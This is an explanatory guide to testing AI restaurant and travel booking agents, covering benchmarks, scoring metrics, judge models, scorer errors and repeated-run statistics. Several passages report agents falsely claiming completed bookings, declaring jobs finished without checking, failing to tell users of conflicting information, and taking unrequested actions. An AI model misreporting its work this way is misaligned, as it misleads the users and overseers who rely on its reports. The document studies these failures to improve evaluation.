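The booking tool is largely responsible for Grok's choice of Flat Iron. A real service would often reject a party above the size limit, and Amazon's interface for Alexa+ has an error code for this. If the simulated tool had rejected the booking, Grok would have had to keep looking. It is also fairly reasonable to trust a confirmation over a general listing, since a restaurant can push two tables together.

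Grok was still at fault for not telling the user that the listing and the confirmation didn't match. The tool also didn't cause Grok to miss Priya's change of mind.

The tester could rerun the task with a tool that enforces the limit of seven. If Grok then found Bill's, the permissive tool probably caused the earlier wrong choice. A tester can also keep such a contradiction on purpose, but must decide beforehand how the agent should handle it.

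The answer key needs the same care. In another LiveGeo task, a user insisted on a gluten-free dinner near Kabukicho in Tokyo. The accepted answer was a hotel whose record didn't mention gluten-free food. An agent that refused to recommend a restaurant without evidence that it served gluten-free food would have failed.

### A correction to the date

*AGIBenchmark* has 24 tasks, ranging from travel booking to code repair, set in fictional organisations. In the ordinary version, the agent has the right information from the start. In the corrected version, it begins with one outdated detail and receives a correction when it first uses that detail. Twelve tasks also have a version in which the first attempt at an important action, such as a booking, gets an unclear reply.

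In one task, the agent must book a train and a hotel for a conference and replace a return journey that no longer works. In the version that includes a correction, the agent is first given a conference date that is one day too late. Its first search or booking call returns a notice with the right date, and the agent fails if it keeps the old one.

The notice usually arrives before the agent has booked anything, so this task tests whether the agent searches again, not whether it can undo a booking. A restaurant test should also include corrections that arrive after the booking.

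The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on Apple computers and single graphics cards. The table gives the number of successful runs:

| Model | Ordinary (24 runs) | Corrected (24 runs) | Ordinary, 12 tasks with actions | Unclear reply (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6 27B Coding | 22 | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
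| Granite 4.2 30B | 17 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LFM2.5 24B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| North Mini Code 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LFM2.5 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

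Of the 129 runs that succeeded in the ordinary version, 52 failed when the agent had to act on a correction. Another 20 runs changed from failure to success. Each model attempted each version once, so some of these changes are due to chance, but the losses outnumber the gains. Nemotron 3 Nano scored zero mostly because the test software couldn't read the format of its tool calls. The study didn't include the large commercial models behind most consumer booking agents.

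### Timeouts and duplicate bookings

A call that is not idempotent, such as Amazon's creation call, can produce a duplicate booking as follows:

1. The agent sends a call to book a table for four at Rosa's at 19:00 on 11 December.
2. The booking service records the reservation.
3. The connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent, which receives a timeout error.
4. The agent sends the same call again.
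5. The service records a second reservation.

The user now has two tables and perhaps two cancellation fees. If the connection had failed before step 2, there would be no reservation and the agent would be right to try again. Because the timeout error is the same in both cases, an agent that always retries will sometimes book twice, and one that never does will sometimes leave the user without a table.

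The agent must therefore check the user's list of reservations before it retries. If the table is listed, the agent should report the reservation and stop. Otherwise, it can send the call again, but it is safer to wait and check a second time first, because the service may be slow to show a new reservation.

Booking services can prevent most duplicates by accepting a unique number with each request and returning the original reservation if the same number arrives again. An agent that can't look up reservations, as on the Alexa+ interface, needs another way to check whether a booking exists, such as looking for a confirmation email or asking the restaurant. The same problem arises when a phone call drops just after the host agrees to a booking. The agent should call back and ask whether the booking was recorded before it requests a table again.

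AGIBenchmark runs each of its 12 action tasks in two versions, and the action takes effect in only one of them. An automatic check confirms that the agent receives identical information in both versions up to and including the unclear reply.

With ordinary replies, the 15 models succeeded in 70 of 180 runs. With an unclear reply, they succeeded in 67 of 180 runs when the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 when it had not. A test that used unclear replies only when the action had taken effect would have found almost no drop in success.

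The models received an unclear reply in 310 runs. Their next steps were as follows:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Looked up the result before any retry | 63 |
| Retried before looking | 12 |
| Did neither successfully | 235 |

Missing bookings were a much bigger problem for these models than duplicates. In 214 of the 235 runs without a successful lookup or retry, the agent submitted the job as finished. None of the 235 runs succeeded when the action had not taken effect. When the action had taken effect, at most 17 of 157 runs produced a duplicate.

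### Testing the scorer with wrong solutions

The scoring program can also contain mistakes. AGIBenchmark checks its scoring with 147 scripted wrong solutions, between four and ten per task. Each script makes a planned mistake and must fail the check intended to catch it. A tester can adapt the seven scripts for the train and hotel task to restaurants:

| Mistake in the travel task | Equivalent mistake in a restaurant test |
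|---|---|
| Keep the old date after a correction | Book Friday after the user has changed to Saturday |
| Book again after an unclear reply without looking | Reserve two tables |
| Treat "submitted" as a completed booking | Report a table that doesn't exist |
| Buy a first-class ticket that the rules forbid | Accept a deposit that the user hasn't approved |
| Leave the unusable return ticket unchanged | Leave a booking for four when the user needs six |
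| Always take the first option | Book the first branch in the list |
| Report the wrong total cost | Tell the user the wrong time |

The scorer must also accept correct solutions. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task and ran it in every applicable version. Four reviewers then looked for other valid solutions that the scorer might reject. In the Luigi's test, for instance, a scorer that accepts only 19:30 would fail an agent that correctly booked 19:15 because 19:30 was full.

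After the runs, the researchers compared the results with those of a second scoring program, written from the task descriptions. Both programs gave the same result on whether the agent had reached its goal in all 1,080 runs, but the researchers found three mistakes in how the original program scored the agents' supporting evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same AI coding assistant helped write both programs and could have misread a task the same way twice.

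Scripted mistakes can expose a faulty booking tool as well as a faulty scorer. A script that tried to book eight people at Flat Iron and checked for a refusal would have shown that LiveGeo's tool accepted bookings it should have refused, before Grok used it.

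## Scoring the booking that was made

Testers commonly score bookings in two ways. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the booking meets every constraint in the request. The constraint satisfaction rate gives partial credit, so a booking that meets four of five constraints scores 0.8. Testers also have to choose a person or program to compare the booking with the request, and either can make mistakes.

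### Two scores for one booking

Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research define both measures in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation*. For one run of a task with *n* constraints, the constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) and the task success (SR) are:

CSR = (1/*n*) × Σ I[*f*(*cᵢ*) = *vᵢ*]

SR = I[CSR = 1]

Here *cᵢ* is a constraint such as the date, *vᵢ* is the value the user asked for, and *f*(*cᵢ*) is the value the scorer finds when the run ends. I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums these results over all *n* constraints. The tester scores an agent by averaging each measure over all tasks.

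Suppose a user asks for an indoor table for four at Luigi's on Mill Road, at 19:30 on Friday 11 December. One agent gets everything right except the hour, and another gets everything right except the branch:

| Constraint | Request | First booking | Second booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Mill Road | Mill Road | Harbour Street |
| Date | 11 December | 11 December | 11 December |
| Time | 19:30 | 20:30 | 19:30 |
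| Party size | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Seating | Indoors | Indoors | Indoors |
| **Task success** | | **0** | **0** |
| **Constraint satisfaction** | | **0.8** | **0.8** |

The first booking may only mean eating an hour late, while the second may send four people to a restaurant that isn't expecting them. Neither measure reflects this difference in harm.

The constraint satisfaction rate also depends on how the tester lists the constraints. If the date and time count as one constraint, the first booking scores 0.75. If the tester instead keeps them separate and adds the user's name and phone number, the same booking scores 0.86. Two agents' rates are comparable only if the tester used the same list for both. The list should include "only one reservation", or an agent that books the right table twice will get full marks.

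For some requests, the scorer must check the booking as a whole. If the user would accept Friday at 19:30 or Saturday at 20:30, a scorer that checks the day and the hour separately will also accept Friday at 20:30. The scorer should compare the booking with each acceptable booking and keep the best score.

An agent can have a high constraint satisfaction rate and still make many unusable bookings. An agent that meets 95% of the constraints in 100 five-constraint tasks has missed 25 constraints. Its task success rate is 75% if the misses fall in 25 different bookings, but 95% if they all fall in the same five. Testers should judge an agent by its task success rate and use constraint satisfaction to find out what goes wrong.

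### Weighting errors by harm

One way to include harm is to give each constraint a weight, then divide the weight of the constraints met by the total weight. Suppose the venue and the date each have a weight of 3, the party size 2, and the hour and the seating 1 each. The late table at Mill Road now scores 0.9 and the table at Harbour Street scores 0.7.

Nothing in the request shows that the branch matters three times as much as the hour, although this ranking seems sensible. For a user with theatre tickets at 21:00, the late table is useless, while the other branch might be five minutes away. Fixed weights also ignore the size of the error, so a table 15 minutes late loses as much as one three hours late.

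The tester can instead grade the error itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that break rules, for example by exposing personal data. It scores each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) and counts only the worst one in each run. The risk is the share of runs with a violation multiplied by the average severity in those runs.

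The numbers chosen for severity can decide which agent looks better. Suppose one agent makes ten minor booking errors in 100 runs and another makes two serious ones:

| Agent | Errors in 100 runs | Risk if a minor error scores 0.25 | Risk if a minor error scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minor | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| B | 2 serious | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Agent A looks worse with the published weight and better with the lower one, although neither agent has changed. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which grades failures in software tasks, people or a model first sort failures into three classes, and the researchers then separately choose a weight for each class. The lowest class is a reference level and does not mean the failure is harmless.

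*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes its severity ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements. Two of its criteria are useful for bookings: whether someone can undo the harm, and whether they can detect the error before it does harm. If a text message shows the wrong hour a week before the dinner, the user can see the error and probably fix it. If the user discovers only at the door that the booking is for another branch, it is too late to prevent the harm.

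The safest approach is to report the number of minor, moderate and serious errors alongside the task success rate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure. A tester who needs a single number should try several sets of severity weights and report whether the ranking of the agents changes.

### BookingArena

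BookingArena, published in February 2026, applies both measures to travel bookings. It has 120 tasks on 20 live websites, including Booking.com, Airbnb and Google Flights. Each site has two easy, two medium and two hard tasks, which average 3.95, 5.45 and 7.30 constraints. A script replaces dates that have passed.

The tasks end at a listing or a shopping cart, so the agents never make a booking, and the results show only whether an agent found and selected the right option. GPT-4o used a screenshot of the last page and its web address to judge whether each constraint was met.

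| Agent | Tasks completed | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 33.0% | 68.7% |
| LG's own agent | 29.9% | 60.2% |
| UI-TARS | 26.7% | 53.6% |
| Browser Use | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.8% | 48.7% |

These scores are out of date, since the Claude version is from October 2024 and the Operator version is from March 2025. The table still shows that the measures can rank agents differently. Claude Computer Use met more constraints than Browser Use but completed fewer tasks.

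For LG's agent, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on other models' runs, Logeswaran and colleagues also report how often it met each of the ten most common constraints:

| Kind of constraint | How often the agent met it |
|---|---|
| Places | Location 79%, departure location 73%, destination 67% |
| Dates | Start 55%, end 47%, departure 56%, return 64% |
| Other | Pet-friendly 50%, rental type 41%, number of guests 25% |

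They suggest that agents do better on locations because they usually fill those in early, while amenities come later and depend on the earlier steps. That doesn't explain why the number of guests scored lowest, since travel sites often ask for it on the first form. The judge may be partly responsible, because it was told to count a constraint as met only if the right value appeared on the last page or in the address. If a listing didn't show the number of guests, the agent would lose the point even if it had entered the number correctly.

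### Why Operator's two scores are so far apart

Operator met more than two thirds of the constraints but completed only a third of the tasks. A gap in this direction is normal, because one missed constraint fails the whole task. In fact, Operator completed more tasks than it would have done if its errors had been independent. In that case, with a 68.7% chance of meeting each constraint, the chance of meeting all *n* would be 0.687 to the power *n*:

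| Difficulty | Average constraints | Expected task success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.95 | 22.7% |
| Medium | 5.45 | 12.9% |
| Hard | 7.30 | 6.5% |

The average is about 14%, less than half of Operator's 33%. This suggests that Operator made many errors in some runs and none in others. If some constraints are harder than others, as they were for LG's agent, independent errors would generally produce even fewer complete successes.

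Differences between websites probably explain part of the clustering. Operator met 98% of the constraints on Orbitz but only 24% on Megabus. Repeating the calculation with each site's own rate gives an expected success rate of about 25%, which closes more than half of the gap. The true effect may be smaller, because each site's rate comes from at most six runs, and one very bad run can lower it a lot.

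Errors can also cluster within a run. A site that blocks the agent early leaves most constraints unmet, and a calendar that shifts the arrival date may shift the departure date too. The averages can't show which of these happened, or whether the agent, the site or the judge caused the errors.

Logeswaran and colleagues blame Operator's low success rate on frequent one-day date errors, but they don't count these errors, and the two averages can't confirm the explanation. The averages imply that Operator's failed runs met about 53% of their constraints on average, whereas a run with one wrong date and no other error would typically have met about 82%. Some failed runs must therefore have met far fewer constraints, although many of the others could still have missed by only a single day.

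### Checking the database

The most direct way to score a booking is to have a program compare the reservation records from before and after the run with the set of acceptable outcomes. The score doesn't depend on what the agent reported, and the same records always get the same score. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a fixed rule isn't checked against a second rater, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right.

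Some database checks pass agents that do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which agents act as customer-service staff. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer wanted something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome was an unchanged database. *Veritas* (2026) found that doing nothing still passes the database comparison in 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench.

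A restaurant test can also pass an agent that does nothing when the restaurant is full, because the correct result is no booking. To pass, the agent should also have to look up the free tables and tell the user that there are none. Testers can expose the problem by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score.

Other checks fail agents that did the job properly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent cancelled the right ones and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the scorer required "1628" in its answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a related banking test in which one extra harmless lookup could fail an agent, because the scorer compared the log of lookups along with the customers' records. The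 developers have since fixed this.

Scoring errors can go in either direction, even within one benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that faulty text matching made agents' scores on WebArena 5.2% too high. But in a set of WebArena runs used for comparison in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), people passed 55% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, while the benchmark's own rules passed only 31%. For OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every run that the scoring scripts had passed and found no false passes. Among the runs the scripts had failed, one reviewer found 37 that should have passed and another found 35. One agent had failed because it named a picture "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names.

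Faults like these are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found problems in 28 tasks, about a third of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. One scorer enforced a rule missing from the instructions. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), reviewers judged the reference answer fully correct for only 79% of the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every end state that counts as success and checking records that should not have changed. For Luigi's, that includes checking that the user's other reservations are still there. Running scripted wrong solutions before the test can reveal false passes. To find false failures, someone has to read a sample of the failed runs.

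### What to show a judge model

When the tester can't read the database, as on most live websites, a person or a judge model has to score the run. A person can open the user's list of reservations or phone the restaurant, but this is slow for hundreds of runs. A judge model is faster, but its verdict depends heavily on the evidence it receives.

Logeswaran and colleagues tested this by giving their judge the agent's action history as well as the last page. It became too generous. If the history showed that the agent had typed "New York" into a field, the judge often assumed that the page had accepted it. The judge's scores also matched people's less closely. The effect differed between agents:

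| Agent | Tasks completed, without history | With history | Constraints met, without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 16.8% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.5% | 23.3% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| LG's own agent | 29.9% | 30.0% | 60.2% | 58.8% |

Since only Claude's scores rose much, the history changed the comparison between agents as well as the overall level.

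The web address also raised scores, and Logeswaran and colleagues consider it useful evidence. In one run, a site blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, but the address still contained the right city, dates and type of rental. That is a fair reason to give partial credit for progress, but it doesn't show that the agent booked anything, so a test of finished reservations should ignore it.

An action history is less misleading when the judge can check it against the screenshots. Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, lists a task's key requirements, selects the most relevant screenshots and assesses them alongside the actions. It does not use the agent's final message. WebVoyager's judge does, and false statements in that message often led it to pass failed runs.

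The last page alone can also mislead. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 931 phone-app runs that people had already scored. A judge using Gemini 3 Flash was right 85.5% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 90.9% when it saw 48 screenshots spread across the run, and more elaborate judges did no better.

A judge can also look for evidence itself. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) explores the app after the agent has finished, much as a person might open "My reservations" to check a booking. On the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, it passed 7.7% of the failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that saw only screenshots. But it reached a verdict on only 82% of the runs.

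Transcripts are weaker evidence than the booking itself. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 τ²-bench conversations. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's closing message reported a completed action even though the database did not match the required result. In these cases, the agent may have made the wrong change or no change at all.

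Advani then tested whether five judge models, with several different prompts, could tell these false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best setup would rank the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign of success, which also helps explain why the T1-Bench judge gave a perfect score for a flight that the agent never booked. A simple program trained on the words in the conversations reached 83% on new tasks, but it needs labelled examples of the kind of conversation it will score.

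The judges in that study were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 with reasoning would rank a successful web-agent run above a failed one about 92% of the time. That comparison included all kinds of failure, many easier to spot than a confident false report.

The same judges were much worse at detecting unrequested actions. The newer models scored between 27% and 34% on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Only 19 runs contained such an action, so the figures are rough. Even so, a tester who wants to catch an extra booking should look for it in the records.

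### How often judges agree with people

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people score every run by six agents. WebJudge, an automated judge using the model o4-mini, agreed with the human scores on 85.7% of the runs. Its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The success rate can be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong, because false passes and false failures offset each other. *StructAgent* (2026) used a similar judge on 150 runs and found 7 false passes and 14 false failures. The judge was wrong on 21 runs (14%), but the success rate was only 4.7 percentage points too low.

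Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds of error separately in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They compared their own judge, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, with two older judges on two sets of runs. In the table, a false pass is a failed run that the judge marked as successful, and a false failure is a successful run that it marked as failed.

| Judge | False passes, 140 runs | False failures, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False failures, 106 runs |
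|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, the older judges became stricter and rejected more of the successful runs. The Universal Verifier passed few of the failed runs but still rejected almost a third of the successful ones. The 106 runs are the fairer test of it, because its designers used the other set while developing the verifier.

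On those 106 runs, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people 64% of the time, compared with 85.7% in Xue and colleagues' study. Both studies used tasks from Online-Mind2Web, but the agents, human scorers and rules for success differed. A tester therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from another study applies to their own tests.

Two people scored each of the 106 runs, and they disagreed on the outcome of about a fifth of them. The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the scorers changed 34 of their verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed or deferred to the verifier. One scorer had marked a search for weekly house cleaning as a success because the agent had selected the "weekly" filter, but the cleaner it recommended came from another site that didn't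 confirm weekly visits. Someone scoring a restaurant booking could make the same mistake by treating an "outdoor seating" filter as proof of an outdoor table.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may use OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, and assume that most users would accept it. But a user who named Resy because they have a credit there might not. The tester should decide before the test whether the agent must use the named platform, and include the decision in the scorer's instructions.

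Agreement is higher when the judge has a precise list to check. Ning and colleagues compared their judge with human scorers on 100 runs in their simulated iPhone. It agreed with them on 95.7% of individual criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks. Only one person scored each run, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed.

### When the scoring form has no place for the error

A judge model can notice a booking error and still leave it out of the score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised the service. The automatic quality check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch of conversations, and none of the 23 defects they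 confirmed in another.

In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or wrong items in the cart. The form had no category for such errors, so the judge filed 113 of the notes under the brand's tone. The system that decided whether a conversation had passed did not use these scores. It reported a failure only if the agent stopped responding or broke one of a few fixed rules.

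This is one company's account of one product, but the fault is easy to repeat. A form that asks whether a restaurant agent was "helpful" and "accurate" leaves the judge to decide how to score a wrong party size. The form should have separate lines for venue, date, time, party size, seating, number of reservations and charges, and an error on any line should fail the run.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

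To find out how often a judge is wrong, the tester can have people score a sample of the runs it passed and a sample of those it failed, ideally with access to the reservation records. If the two error rates are stable, the true success rate is approximately:

(share of runs passed − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 950 right. The judge fails 10% of the correct bookings and passes 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 855 correct bookings and 10 wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 86.5%. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives (0.865 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), which is the true rate of 95%.

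The correction is least reliable for good agents, because most of their apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. In this example, only 40 of the 135 bookings the judge marked as failures were wrong. A small mistake in the estimated error rates could therefore hide a real difference between two agents. Zhang and colleagues also note that the correction does not work if the scorer reports no failures, since there is nothing to correct.

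The error rates apply only to the judge that the tester measured. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that up to one verdict in six changed when the same model graded the same work twice. These changes had little effect on the average scores, but switching to a different family of judge model raised or lowered them. The tester should keep the same model and instructions throughout, and measure the error rates again if either changes.

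People should also read some of the runs that the judge passed. If they checked only the 135 apparent failures in the example, they would find the 95 correct bookings among them but miss the 10 wrong bookings that the judge passed.

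## Repeating the test and estimating the failure rate

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one booking in ten wrong passes a single test 90% of the time and five tests in a row 59% of the time.

Results change between runs because a model chooses its output partly at random, pages load at different speeds, and a simulated user may word the same answer differently. Making the model less random doesn't eliminate this variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each of a set of desktop tasks, first as usual and then with the model always choosing its most likely output. OpenCUA's share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0%, but a Qwen model's share fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Both models still completed some tasks in one run and failed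 them in another.

### Success every time and success at least once

Two measures with similar names describe repeated runs. The first, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The second, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Programmers use pass@k because they can generate several pieces of code, test them and keep one that works. Someone using an agent to book a restaurant can't do this, because each attempt may reserve a table.

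An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a pass@8 of 99.6% but a pass^8 of 0.4%. Even researchers mix up the names. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives GPT-4o's results on one test as 61% for pass@1 and 25% for pass@8. The 25% is actually pass^8, since extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimates for that task are:

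pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, so the first formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose an agent tries to book the table at Luigi's ten times and gets it right nine times. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. It would have been 100% with ten correct bookings and 2% with eight. The formula is right on average, but when *k* is close to *n*, one run can greatly change the result for a single task, so the tester needs many tasks or many more runs than *k*.

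### Agents with the same average

Three agents can all succeed 95% of the time and still differ in how often they succeed eight times in a row:

| How the failures are spread | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 95% of the time | 95% | 66% |
| Half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 90% of the time | 95% | 72% |
| 95% of tasks always succeed and 5% never do | 95% | 95% |

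A tester can't determine from the average alone which of these agents they have. If the same few tasks always fail, the tester can look for the cause and warn users about that kind of request, which isn't possible when any task may fail.

Pass^8 applies to a user who makes the same request eight times, such as booking a weekly table at a favourite restaurant. A user who makes eight unrelated requests, picked at random from the test's tasks, has a 66% chance of getting eight correct bookings with any of the three agents, because that chance depends only on the agent's average success rate.

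Frequent users are likely to see errors even from a good agent. If an agent succeeds on 98% of bookings and its errors are independent, a user who makes 50 bookings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one error.

A task that an agent fails every time may also have a faulty answer key. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task that the model rarely or never passed.

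### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, which include booking, changing and cancelling flights. Besides comparing database records, its scorer checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed.

GPT-4o was the best model tested in 2024, with an average success rate of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, meaning the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have done some tasks very reliably and others rarely.

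Current models do much better on those tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) corrected faulty tasks and added harder ones, including bank support tasks that require searching 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 scored highest on the bank tasks as of May 2026.

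Other groups now publish results from repeated runs too. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks that required changing data in software products, with three attempts per task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, 104 of which concern travel and hotel bookings.

| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every attempt | Attempts |
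|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-knowledge* | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 4 |
| *E-Bench* | Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 3 |
| Li, Ko and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Li, Ko and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Li, Ko and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |

The tests used different numbers of attempts, so the fourth column is comparable only within one test. In the 20-attempt test, Claude Opus 5 was 9 points ahead of Kimi K3 on average success rate but 30 points ahead on the share of tasks completed in every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so anyone who saw only its best attempts would think it could do nearly all of them.

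Agents do worse by voice than by text. On the 278 tasks in *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio. Sierra reports that the voice agents completed 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or email address and then could not identify the customer. These agents were answering calls from customers, whereas a restaurant-booking agent makes the call, so the figures are only a rough guide to phone bookings.

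### How many runs a claim needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails 3% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure. After 100 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. When no run fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

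The table gives the number of runs needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a chosen level:

| Failure rate is below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good enough will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

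Comparing two good agents takes even more runs. For true success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of runs per agent is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). Telling 95% from 98% takes roughly 585 runs per agent, and telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300.

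Published benchmarks are often much smaller. Operator scored 33% on 120 tasks in BookingArena, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The three-point gap between Operator and LG's agent could easily be due to chance.

If a judge model scored the runs, correcting for its mistakes widens the margin of error further. With the judge that failed 10% of correct bookings and passed 20% of wrong ones, the correction divides by 0.70, which makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens it even more.

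### More runs or more tasks

These calculations assume that every run is independent, but 20 runs of one task are more alike than single runs of 20 different tasks. For *T* tasks with *n* runs each, the uncertainty in the average comes from two sources:

(standard error)² ≈ (variance between tasks ÷ *T*) + (variance between runs ÷ (*T* × *n*))

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large. Running the same tasks more times reduces the chance error that comes from variation between runs, but not the chance error that comes from the choice of tasks.

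Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 50.0% of 2,080 booking runs, with 20 attempts at each of 104 tasks. The standard error would have been 1.1 points if the runs had been independent, but Li, Ko and colleagues calculated 4.4 points. Running each task once would have given about 4.9 points, so the other 19 attempts hardly improved the estimate of the average, although they were essential for measuring how often the agent succeeded in all 20 attempts at a task. A tester who mainly wants the average should spend the budget on new requests.

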